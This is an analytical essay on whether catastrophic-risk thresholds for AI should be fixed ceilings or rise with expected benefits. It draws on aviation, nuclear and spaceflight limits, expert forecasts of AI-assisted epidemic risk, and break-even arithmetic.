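# Benefit-Weighted and Fixed Thresholds for Catastrophic AI Risk

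## What a catastrophic risk threshold is and where benefits can enter it

A catastrophic risk threshold is the highest chance of very large harm that a developer or regulator will accept from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. They set it before anyone assesses the system. Suppose a company has trained a model that will be useful to biologists and to millions of other customers. Its safety staff have installed the safeguards they know how to build, and they estimate that releasing the model would still add 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in ten thousand, to the probability that someone causes an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in the coming year. The company would use a threshold to decide whether that added risk is too high.

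Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, use a figure of the same size in an example about a model whose instructions might help a malicious actor acquire a biological weapon. They point out that a company making such a decision necessarily accepts some level of risk, even if it has never written down a limit. The dispute is about whether a model's benefits should affect that limit. Regulators accept harsher side effects in a cancer drug than in a headache pill, and some people would treat AI the same way. Others want one limit for every system, however useful.

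### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

In this literature, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, most simply by multiplying them. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring and regulating AI risk, starts from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition and treats risk as the expected harm over a stated period, which is the sum of each outcome's probability times its harm. In the release example, the expected harm is at least ten deaths (0.0001 times 100,000).

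An industrial process certain to kill ten people would have the same expected harm, but some regulators deliberately treat such cases differently. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, the Dutch nuclear regulator tolerates a yearly chance of one in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people, but only one in a billion for an accident that kills a thousand. An accident that kills a hundred times as many people must be ten thousand times less likely. So a limit for catastrophes usually specifies both a severity and a probability, rather than only their product.

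A risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, on the probability and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. Older industries have them. US aviation guidance allows a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

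AI developers mostly use capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safety measures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this kind of threshold as the most common in developers' safety policies. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) read twelve such policies and found none that defined tolerable risk by both severity and probability, although OpenAI and xAI had put figures on severity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still describes the field's thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

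The reason is that risk depends on more than a company can test. It can check whether its model answers hard questions in virology, but to estimate the resulting risk it would also have to know how many people want to cause an epidemic, how competent they are, whether they can get access to the model and how well society would respond. Koessler and colleagues add that there is little data from past incidents, and that companies know what their models can do while governments hold the intelligence on malicious actors. Capability thresholds don't require this information, but they show that a harm is possible without showing how likely it is. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) repeat this criticism two years later in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

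A change in AI capabilities can be translated into an estimate of risk. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* supposes that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and that it also helps them plan an attack. Using historical cases and expert opinion, it estimates that the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which it equates to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Koessler and colleagues recommend working in the opposite direction. They suggest that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would exceed it, and then rely mainly on those capability thresholds when making decisions. Companies following this advice would still have to judge what risk is acceptable, but they would do so when setting the capability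 thresholds.

### Scope

A probability of catastrophe is useful as a limit only once the harm, period, place and activity it covers are specified. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly requires anyone who states such a probability to define the event, deployment context and time span, and to give the evidence and assumptions behind the figure.

The table shows how much this matters by restating one forecast in five ways. The forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The table assumes that AI causes the whole increase, that the years are independent, and that ten developers with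 four releases a year each contribute equally.

| Scope of the limit | Figure to compare with it |
|---|---|
| Total risk over five years | 7.3% |
| Total risk in one year | 1.5% |
| Risk added by all AI developers in one year | 1.2 percentage points |
| Risk added by one developer in one year | 0.12 percentage points |
| Risk added by one release | 0.03 percentage points |

A limit of "1%" would rule out the activity in the top three rows and permit it in the bottom two, even though every row reflects the same beliefs about the world. Regulators who split or merge limits therefore have to adjust the numbers. US rocket-launch rules once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. They now have a single limit of 100 in a million for all three hazards combined, which is about as strict. If a government decided that its citizens should bear at most a one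 in 10,000 risk from AI in a year, but allowed each of ten developers to impose that much, it would permit roughly ten times the risk it intended.

Koessler and colleagues discuss further choices of this kind. A twelve-month window would suit the business calendar, but a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so the window would miss a harm that arrives in the third year. American nuclear limits cover people living within one mile of a plant, or within fifty miles for societal risk, but a model sold worldwide can contribute to harm anywhere. The limit also needs a rule for causation. At a minimum, the harm must not have happened without the model. A regulator may also want to confine the limit to direct effects, which would include an attack carried out with the model's help but not the job losses it causes.

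The bottom three rows of the table refer to marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to a chosen baseline. For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer marginal risk to total risk, provided it is expressed in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Dangers that AI itself creates have no existing risk to subtract, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system lack the usual kind of baseline.

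The main difficulty is choosing the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. If each new model may add 0.01 percentage points to the risk from the model before it, twenty successive releases could all pass and together raise the risk by 0.2 points. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as a baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in the overall risk. The equal split in the table hides a related difficulty. If nine other companies already sell a model that would help an attacker just as much, the tenth can claim, perhaps correctly, that its release adds almost nothing.

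### Defining a threshold and applying it

Once the scope is settled, benefits can enter when people define the threshold, when they apply it, or not at all. Standard risk management already separates these steps. An organisation chooses its criteria at the planning stage and only later compares the results of its risk analysis with them. People who define a threshold ask how much risk society should bear for the sake of a whole class of activity, such as nuclear power or general-purpose AI, while those who apply it assess a single reactor or model.

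Much of the disagreement about benefits depends on whether a writer is discussing how to define a threshold or how to use it. Safety guidance often holds that benefits should not count once a risk is above the unacceptable level. In a footnote, Koessler and colleagues interpret this as advice about using a threshold. They write that whoever defines the threshold should always take benefits into account, and that greater benefits can justify a higher, less strict limit. On this reading, a regulator can consistently weigh the benefits of AI when setting the threshold and then refuse to consider them when an applicant raises them.

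Regulators have weighed benefits when defining risk thresholds in other industries. American nuclear regulators considered the risks of coal, the competing way to make electricity. Maritime regulators estimated how much benefit aviation delivers for each death it risks, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applied that ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since a fundamental scientific advance may earn its developer little. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has explained that it does not apply precisely the same limits to every industry as to nuclear power, because some hazards are arguably more readily acceptable than others.

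Benefits can also be left out at both moments. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* traces work on "red lines" for AI partly to arms control and to the ethics of absolute constraints. Someone who starts from those ideas may hold that nobody is entitled to impose more than a certain chance of death on other people, whatever those people stand to gain. Copying existing limits is less principled but has much the same result. As far as Koessler and colleagues could tell, most regulators reviewed the limits of other industries or countries and copied them, so any judgement about benefits in the resulting number was made by someone else about a different technology.

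In the opening example, whether the company can release its model depends on when the regulator considers benefits. Suppose the regulator has set a limit of one in 100,000 per release after considering the benefits AI as a whole might bring. The company's model has a risk of one in 10,000, so it fails. If benefits also count when the regulator applies the limit, the company can submit evidence that its model will speed up vaccine development, and the tolerated risk may rise enough to allow the release. But that evidence would come from a company that wants to sell a model it has already built. A limit for the whole class avoids this problem, but it applies equally to a model that would speed up vaccine development and one that would mostly write advertisements.

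In practice, the moments can be hard to separate. A regulator that revised its limit for every new generation of models, or defined a separate class for each important model, would in effect be weighing the benefits of particular systems. Benefits can also enter through capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a company might learn that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk, yet leave it unchanged because the capabilities are so beneficial. Benefits would then have decided the case, even though the company's risk threshold appeared fixed.

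### Three positions

Supporters of a fixed ceiling want a risk threshold that stays the same regardless of a particular system's expected benefits. Benefits may have been considered when the threshold was set, but developers cannot cite them to justify exceeding it.

Supporters of a benefit-weighted threshold would tolerate more risk from a system with greater expected benefits, up to the break-even risk, which is the probability of catastrophe at which expected benefit equals expected harm. In the economic model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a social planner likewise tolerates a higher risk of extinction when AI brings more growth, though a strongly risk-averse planner tolerates almost none.

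A combined rule requires a system's risk to stay under a fixed ceiling and its benefits to outweigh that risk. Some versions add a duty to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means cutting it until further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth.

### Probabilities that rest on judgement

All of these rules require a probability of catastrophe, and for AI that probability rests largely on judgement. Ziosi and colleagues note that analysts may have to ask experts where historical data is sparse or absent, and that the limits of this method for frontier AI are still underexplored.

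The limited evidence available suggests that experts can estimate catastrophic risk only within wide limits. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. The same people predicted the result of a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Their median forecast was that 27% of those with access to language models would complete the three core tasks. In the trial, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. After learning this, the group lowered its median estimate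 for the outbreak to 0.2%. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about what stronger ones can do.

The earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute makes the figures look even less reliable. Its median expert put the risk at 1.5% a year if AI matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test, which OpenAI's o3 model had done by April 2025. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters some months later and got 0.3%. They asked different people a slightly broader question, so the comparison is rough, but a ceiling of 1% a year on total risk would fall between the two answers. A benefit-weighted threshold would compare the same uncertain probability with a forecast of benefits that is also subject to error.

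## The case for a fixed ceiling

Supporters of a fixed ceiling can agree that AI's benefits may be enormous, but they deny that larger benefits entitle a developer to expose everyone to a larger chance of catastrophe. They argue that the people exposed have not agreed to the risk, that nobody can undo an extinction, and that companies overrate products they have already built. They add that a regulator who weighs benefits has to rely on doubtful estimates of both benefit and risk, while one who enforces a ceiling needs only the risk estimate.

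### Consent

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the argument from consent. TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*, a summary of one of his interviews, quotes him as saying that the heads of AI companies are "playing Russian roulette with every human being on Earth, without our permission". In Fortune (2026), he warned that human civilisation could become "collateral damage" in the development of systems that overpower their makers.

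Airline passengers accept some risk in return for a journey, but an AI-assisted epidemic could kill people who have never used an AI model as easily as it could kill the developer's customers. Under a benefit-weighted threshold, a regulator adds up gains and losses across everyone, and may therefore approve a system that leaves most people worse off. Suppose a system would give one billion people gains worth $10,000 each and impose a one in 10,000 chance of death on all eight billion people alive. A regulator who valued each life at $10 million would count the 800,000 expected deaths as $8 trillion in harm, weigh that against $10 trillion in benefits, and approve the system. Seven billion people would then bear the risk and receive nothing. The winners could afford to compensate them, but the rule doesn't require it.

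Regulators in other fields already consider who bears a risk as well as how large it is. Koessler and colleagues list consent among the recognised grounds for accepting a risk, and note that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

Critics can object that requiring consent would rule out too much. Nobody asks the people under a flight path whether they accept the chance of a crash, and if each had a veto there would be no flights. Defenders answer that a very low limit can stand in for consent that is impossible to collect. Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators cap the yearly risk of death to an individual at one in a million. A risk that small adds little to those people already run, and most people impose similar risks on their neighbours by using roads and electricity. It is therefore reasonable to ask someone to accept it even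 if they gain nothing from the activity. A 1% chance of death would need a much better justification.

This answer works less well for people who want to take the risk. Someone with a fatal illness might gladly accept a 1% chance of catastrophe for a good chance of a cure. That patient could take a dangerous drug without endangering anyone else, but the risk from AI is taken by everyone or by no one. Either the patient loses a chance of survival or other people face a danger they would have refused. Proponents of the argument from consent give priority to the people who refuse, and they have to defend that priority.

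People's stated preferences only partly support a fixed ceiling. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 933 Australians. In the survey, 94% expected AI to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe even in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by twenty years. Eighty percent supported delaying advanced AI by ten years if that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even fifty-year delays.

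The first two answers are hard to reconcile. If 94% wanted aviation-grade safety and only half refused the 1% gamble, then at least two in five respondents wanted aviation-grade safety without ruling out the gamble. Perhaps they took "aviation standards" loosely. Perhaps they want strict safety in general but would relax it for a large enough benefit, which is the benefit-weighted view. The question about delay compares two levels of risk, so it shows that people would accept a delay for more safety, but not whether they would accept the remaining 0.5% risk. Noetel also argues that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than the public wants, citing forecasters who put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%. That multiple depends on how one converts a risk spread over decades into one comparable with the risk of a single flight. The survey covers one country and asks about hypothetical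 bargains, but it is good evidence that many people would not accept a 1% risk in exchange for very large benefits.

### Harm that nobody can undo

After a plane crash, investigators look for the cause, insurers pay the families and regulators change the rules. Nobody would be left to learn from human extinction or be compensated for it, and a collapse of civilisation might destroy the institutions that do this work. Koessler and colleagues consider it prudent to leave a larger safety margin for harms that are more consequential and irreversible.

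Irreversibility also makes it worth giving up a good deal for small reductions in risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* reaches this conclusion even when the risk of doom is low. The delay in the Australian survey shows why, if the catastrophe is extinction. Waiting ten years means giving up ten years of AI's benefits to lower the chance of extinction by 4.5 percentage points. Waiting is the better choice if humanity's whole future is worth more than about 220 years of those benefits (10 divided by 0.045).

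But this calculation still depends on AI's yearly benefits, and large enough benefits would change the answer. Irreversibility by itself therefore supports a very low break-even risk, but a supporter of a fixed ceiling must also claim that no benefit could make up for extinction. Taken literally, that claim would forbid any chance of extinction, much as the Delaney Clause in US law forbids food additives that cause cancer.

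Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects that once extinction appears on one side of a calculation, almost any sacrifice on the other looks tolerable, even though an outcome's severity is little evidence of its probability. This is a good objection to weighing an unlimited loss against ordinary benefits, but it has much less force against a ceiling. A regulator who sets a limit of one in 100 million can regard extinction as beyond compensation and still allow anything with a risk below that limit. Describing the catastrophe more vividly doesn't make the limit stricter, so the argument has to be about probability, as the article recommends.

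### A number fixed in advance

Suppose the company in the opening example had set itself a limit of one in 100,000, and its model's risk is estimated at one in 10,000, ten times the limit. By now the company has paid for the training, its customers are waiting and a rival may be close to releasing something similar. Its managers will find it easy to believe that the higher risk is acceptable, given what the model could do for vaccine research. They might be right, but they would probably believe it even if they were wrong.

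Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds in general, if set in advance, keep companies from calling a risk acceptable in hindsight, which they have strong incentives to do. They concede that managers who can't move the limit can try to lower the risk estimate instead. An estimate of the risk from a biological attack might multiply the probabilities of five stages, from having the idea to releasing the weapon. An assessor who lowered each probability by 37% would cut the estimate to a tenth of its original value, which is all the company needs, and no single change would look outrageous.

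Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage to a different assessor, bringing in outsiders and having regulators check the results. An assessor who handles only one stage would find it harder to steer the total under the limit. These precautions should reduce manipulation, but the assessors may all share the same mistaken assumptions.

Who sets the ceiling also matters, because a company that sets its own can change it when it becomes inconvenient. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in US aviation the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than any manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) says that governments have so far left this political question to the companies in AI.

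Even if a regulator controls the ceiling, a government could also fix a benefit-weighted rule in advance, for example by tolerating one extra chance in a billion of catastrophe for every $10 billion of yearly benefit. Companies could not change that formula in hindsight either. Committing early therefore favours a fixed ceiling only if companies could inflate a forecast of benefits more easily than they could understate a risk, or if letting them do both is worse than letting them only understate the risk.

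### One estimate or two

Both rules need an estimate of the probability of harm, but a benefit-weighted threshold also needs a forecast of the system's benefits to medicine, science and the economy. Caputo and colleagues, reporting on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, favour considering benefits alongside risks. But they write that benefits remain difficult to estimate and that useful comparisons will require more work on measurement. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it does not handle public goods or unquantifiable harms well.

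If the estimates of risk and benefit could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the comparison between them could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The typical error would be much smaller if the errors were honest and independent, because they would often partly cancel. But a company that wants to release its model has reason to understate the risk and overstate the benefit, and those errors compound.

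The obvious objection to a fixed ceiling is that it leaves out benefits, which still matter. If one system would plausibly save a thousand times as many lives as another, a regulator could distinguish them even with estimates that are off by a factor of ten, and ignoring the difference throws away useful information. Supporters of a ceiling can reply that it only stops regulators from using benefits to excuse a risk above the limit, and that regulators remain free to consider benefits below it. This reply is persuasive if the ceiling is set sensibly, but a ceiling that is far too strict will make regulators reject systems with obvious benefits.

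Another weakness in the argument is that the one remaining estimate is very unreliable. The middle half of the expert answers on epidemic risk described earlier spanned a factor of two hundred. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions about AI but not, for now, determine them. A strict ceiling works much better in industries where engineers can calculate the risk.

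### Limits in aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power

The US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours means one such failure in a century for a fleet that flies ten million hours a year. Nobody tests an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers combine the failure rates of parts they can test. If a plane has three independent hydraulic systems and each fails once in a thousand hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. AI developers can copy aviation's limit far more easily than the method that makes it credible, because they don't know how to divide a model into independent parts with measured failure rates.

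The US limit for a rocket launch is 100 expected public casualties per million launches. That figure is a hundred thousand times higher than the aviation limit, but it applies to a whole launch, and launches are rare. At a hundred launches a year, it allows one expected casualty per century. This is stricter than the aviation limit for the imagined fleet, since an airliner may carry hundreds of people.

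The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases its safety goals on the risks people already face. For an average person living near a plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the existing risk of accidental death, and the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the existing risk of dying of cancer. The background risk of accidental death is around five in 10,000 a year, so the first goal comes to about one in two million a year. Koessler and colleagues describe the Commission's use of such figures as unusual because it relies on them mainly to decide which safety measures are adequate.

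The Dutch nuclear limit caps the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people at 10⁻⁵ divided by N².

| Deaths in one accident | N | Highest tolerated probability per year | Expected deaths per year at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 in a billion | 0.000001 |

A regulator who cared only about expected deaths would divide by N, and the last column would be the same in every row. Dividing by N² instead cuts the tolerated probability a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in deaths. People who worry about AI catastrophes might want to adopt this rule.

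The formula gives strange results at that scale. For an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, it would set a limit of one in ten trillion a year, which the model in the opening example would exceed by a factor of a billion. For the death of all eight billion people, the limit would be about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year. No analysis of a new technology could show that an event is that unlikely, because the chance of a mistake in the analysis would always be greater. Whoever sets a ceiling for AI catastrophes therefore has to set it higher than the formula would, and the Dutch rule doesn't specify how much higher.

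### Ceilings proposed for AI

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell starts from nuclear power. He says that if one in ten million a year is an acceptable chance of a meltdown, then an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Shortform's summary of a podcast interview (2025) gives a similar figure of less than one in 100 million a year.

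Russell concludes that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Those multiples correspond to an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. The article also cites higher estimates, including the 25% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity given by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. If that harm were extinction and the whole 25% risk fell within ten years, the yearly risk would be about 2.8%, which is three million to thirty million times Russell's limit.

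Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year is lenient in one respect, although it sounds extremely strict. It is only ten to a hundred times tighter than the limit for a meltdown, while extinction would kill vastly more people. With eight billion people alive, it amounts to 80 expected deaths a year, compared with about 150 in commercial aviation by Noetel's figure. So Russell is asking for something close to airline safety, at least if we count only people alive now. He has not derived the number from a formula, and someone who gave weight to future generations could argue for a much lower one.

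Expert judgement also can't show that a system meets a limit this low, because no panel of experts can distinguish a risk of one in 100 million from one in a million. A developer would need something closer to the engineering calculations used for aircraft. Russell hopes for AI systems that come with mathematical proofs of safety, but people who doubt such proofs are possible will read his ceiling as a ban.

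An older figure comes from the Manhattan Project, whose physicists asked in 1942 whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who led one of the project's laboratories, discussed the danger with the novelist Pearl Buck, who published an account in *The American Weekly* in 1959. As the science journalist Horgan retells it in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Compton approved the first atomic test after calculating that the odds were slightly less than one in three million. Nautilus, citing Buck's article, reports that Compton decided beforehand to proceed only if the chance was below three in a million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), co-written by the physicist Max Tegmark, gives the figure as three in 100,000 and calls the story apocryphal.

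The largest of these numbers is ninety times the smallest. The accounts also disagree about whether Compton chose the number beforehand as a ceiling or calculated it and then found it reassuring. In the second case it was an estimate, and his limit could have been anywhere above it.

Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem in 1942 and later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, remembered no such probability. In an interview Horgan published in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, he said he had been completely certain that the test would not ignite the air. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* likewise reports that the calculations showed ignition to be "incredibly impossible". The physicists had worked out that the reactions could not release energy faster than the atmosphere would lose it. Any remaining probability was the chance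 that they had made a mistake, which they could not calculate from their equations. Compton's figure is therefore weak evidence that anyone in 1945 applied a numerical limit to the risk of extinction.

Tegmark has revived the idea for AI anyway. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence or risk it escaping human control* (2025), he urged companies to make a calculation like Compton's before releasing very powerful systems, and estimated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He and his co-authors use the name "Compton constant" for the probability that such a system escapes human control. They note that experts have no consensus on its value. The constant is an estimate of risk, so a government that adopted it would still have to choose a ceiling. If the risk were 90%, the choice would hardly matter, because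 even the loosest version of Compton's figure is 30,000 times lower.

Caputo and colleagues propose something closer to ordinary industrial practice. Companies would sort their systems into tiers from "acceptable" to "unacceptable", ideally by the probability and severity of harm, and would not deploy a system if safeguards could not reduce its risk to an acceptable level. In one illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not, but the real cut-offs would depend on how much risk society is willing to bear. They would use qualitative scenarios for harms whose severity they think is hard to estimate, such as loss of control.

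The proposals are so far apart partly because they concern different harms. A 1% limit on the chance of "serious harm" may be reasonable if the harm is an expensive cyberattack but absurd if it is extinction. Even when the harm is clear, though, there is little agreement on the limit. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it was still unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. It is easier to agree that some risks are too high. MIT Sloan reports that experts judged five kinds of AI risk to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome even with pragmatic safeguards. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, said that risks at that level would be considered intolerable in nuclear power and aviation.

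### Benefits behind the ceilings

The most serious objection to all these precedents is that regulators had benefits in mind when they set the limits. The US nuclear regulators' comparison with coal is the clearest example. A society with no use for electricity would have had no reason to tolerate reactor accidents. If benefits helped to set the nuclear limit, supporters of a fixed ceiling can't present it as proof that safety limits ignore benefits.

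The variation between countries and industries supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Koessler and colleagues cite a review by Sandia National Laboratories of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, British authorities regarded a yearly probability above one in 10,000 as unacceptable and one in a million as acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss environment office set the corresponding limits at one in a billion and one in 100 billion, each 100,000 times stricter. An accident with a yearly probability of one in 100 million would be acceptable under the British limits and unacceptable under the Swiss ones.

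Benefits, the cost of making tunnels safer, and national habit might each explain some of this gap. Few of the regulators had carried out a systematic cost-benefit analysis, so we can't assume that every number reflects a careful judgement about benefits. But the gap shows that AI regulators have no standard figure for large accidents that they could simply adopt.

The same problem affects the ceilings proposed for AI. Russell reasons from an acceptable meltdown risk to an acceptable extinction risk. If the meltdown figure partly reflects a judgement about the value of nuclear electricity, so does the extinction figure, even though it is meant for AI. Compton's supposed limit also reflected an expected benefit. According to Nautilus, he and Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work on the bomb, pressed ahead because they feared that Germany would build one first. Buck quoted Compton as saying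 it would be better to live under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind", but if her account is right, he accepted a small risk of doing so.

Supporters of a fixed ceiling can accept most of this and still distinguish between setting a threshold and applying it. A government weighs travel time against deaths when it sets a speed limit, but the police don't weigh them again for each driver who is late. The limit is fixed in the sense that drivers can't negotiate a higher one, however the government chose it.

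This defence preserves the arguments about motivated reasoning and contested estimates, because both concern what happens when a company seeks permission. It does less for the arguments about consent and extinction. If a regulator traded some people's safety for other people's gains when it set the ceiling, those who never consented have little reason to care that it did so only once. And if benefits can raise the ceiling for the whole technology, the regulator is still trading a risk of extinction for those benefits.

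Setting a fixed ceiling may also require an estimate of AI's benefits. Koessler and colleagues suggest that these benefits may be unlike those of any other industry, in which case copying another industry's limit would make little sense and a systematic cost-benefit analysis might be necessary. A public body would then have to forecast the benefits of AI as a whole, which is harder than forecasting those of one model. But that body would have nothing to sell, and critics would have time to examine its forecast.

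A regulator could avoid that forecast by following the American nuclear goals and tying the ceiling to risks people already face. The median expert in the later of the two surveys described above put the chance of a major human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%. If AI could add no more than 0.1% of that, the ceiling would be three in a million a year, and the model in the opening example would exceed it more than thirtyfold. The middle half of the experts' answers would put the ceiling anywhere from one in 20 million to one in 100,000. The regulator would also have to justify a share of 0.1% rather than 1%, and it is hard to see how it could do so without some view of what AI is worth.

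## The case for letting expected benefits raise the tolerated risk

Supporters of a benefit-weighted threshold object that a fixed ceiling treats a trivial product and a cure for cancer alike. Suppose two models each carry the opening example's one in 10,000 risk of an epidemic, or ten expected deaths. One would write slightly better advertisements, and the other would speed up cancer research enough to save 5,000 lives. A ceiling of one in 100,000 would rule out both, giving up those 5,000 lives to avoid the cancer model's ten expected deaths. Raising the ceiling to one in 1,000 would allow the cancer model, but it would also expose people to ten expected deaths for slightly better advertisements.

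A regulator who weighed benefits, as drug regulators already do, would treat the two cases differently. This approach can also be stricter than a fixed ceiling, because the regulator could refuse the advertising model at a risk that many ceilings would allow.

Refusing a beneficial system also leads to deaths, although nobody can name the patients it would have saved. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. That is about 62 million a year. If an AI system could prevent even 1% of those deaths, about 620,000 more people would die if it were delayed by a year. A regulator who counts only the deaths a system might cause will overlook these people.

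### The break-even risk

The simplest benefit-weighted threshold comes from comparing expected gain with expected loss. Let B be the gain if all goes well, L the loss in a catastrophe, and p the probability of the catastrophe. Both B and L are measured against not proceeding. Going ahead brings B with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p, so it is worthwhile if

(1 − p)B ≥ pL.

Adding pB to both sides gives B ≥ p(B + L). The highest probability that satisfies this condition is the break-even risk:

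p = B / (B + L).

The table sets L at 1,000 and varies B.

| Gain (B) | Break-even risk | Break-even risk if the gain doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1% | 2% |
| 100 | 9% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 67% |

For most products B will be far smaller than L. B + L is then almost equal to L, so the limit is close to B/L, and a forecaster who doubles the estimate of B roughly doubles the risk that the rule allows. The effect weakens in the lower rows because a probability can't exceed 100%.

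The break-even risk is a maximum, since society would do equally well without a system whose risk is that high.

Putting money values on B and L shows how strict the rule can be. US government agencies already weigh money against lives when they decide which safety measures are worth paying for. Platypus Economics, an economics newsletter, gives the example of airbags, which cost American car buyers about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives. That is $1.2 million per life saved, well below the roughly $10 million at which the agencies value a life. At the agencies' figure, the lives of all eight billion people are worth $80 quadrillion. If L is that large, the break-even risk of extinction is about one in 8 million for a system worth $10 billion and one in 80,000 for a system worth $1 trillion.

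The same arithmetic gives the benefit above which a fixed limit would exclude some systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms. On these values, Russell's looser limit of one in 100 million a year would do so for systems worth more than $800 million a year. Russell could answer that setting L at $80 quadrillion leaves out everyone not yet born. A larger L would lower the break-even risk towards his limit or below it.

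### What people and regulators have accepted

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from behaviour how much extra risk people accept for extra benefit. He compared deaths with benefits across several activities, assuming that national accident records reveal stable preferences. He concluded that the accepted risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit (Otway and Cohen, *Revealed Preferences*, 1975). Twice the benefit would justify eight times the risk, whereas the break-even formula allows at most twice the risk. He also concluded that people accept voluntary risks, such as those of a dangerous sport, about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

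Part of his evidence came from miners, whose accident rates rose with roughly the cube of their wages. Otway and Cohen objected that miners earn most of their wages for the work and only some for the danger. When they subtracted basic pay, which they put at $2 an hour, the remaining pay rose roughly in proportion to the risk. Suppose one mine pays $3 an hour and another, with twice the accident rate, pays $4. The total wage is only a third higher at the second mine, so the risk seems to climb steeply with pay, but the payment for danger is twice as high, at $2 instead of $1.

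Otway and Cohen also refitted Starr's data on activities such as driving, flying and using electricity. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit. For involuntary ones it rose with about the sixth power, but they fitted that curve to only three points after dropping natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit. For one of the three, electricity, Starr put the benefit at about $1,000 per person, while Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gives about $100. If tolerated risk rose with the cube of benefit, that difference would change it a thousandfold. They thought a simple mathematical law was unlikely, although they accepted that perceived benefits and perceived costs are related in some way.

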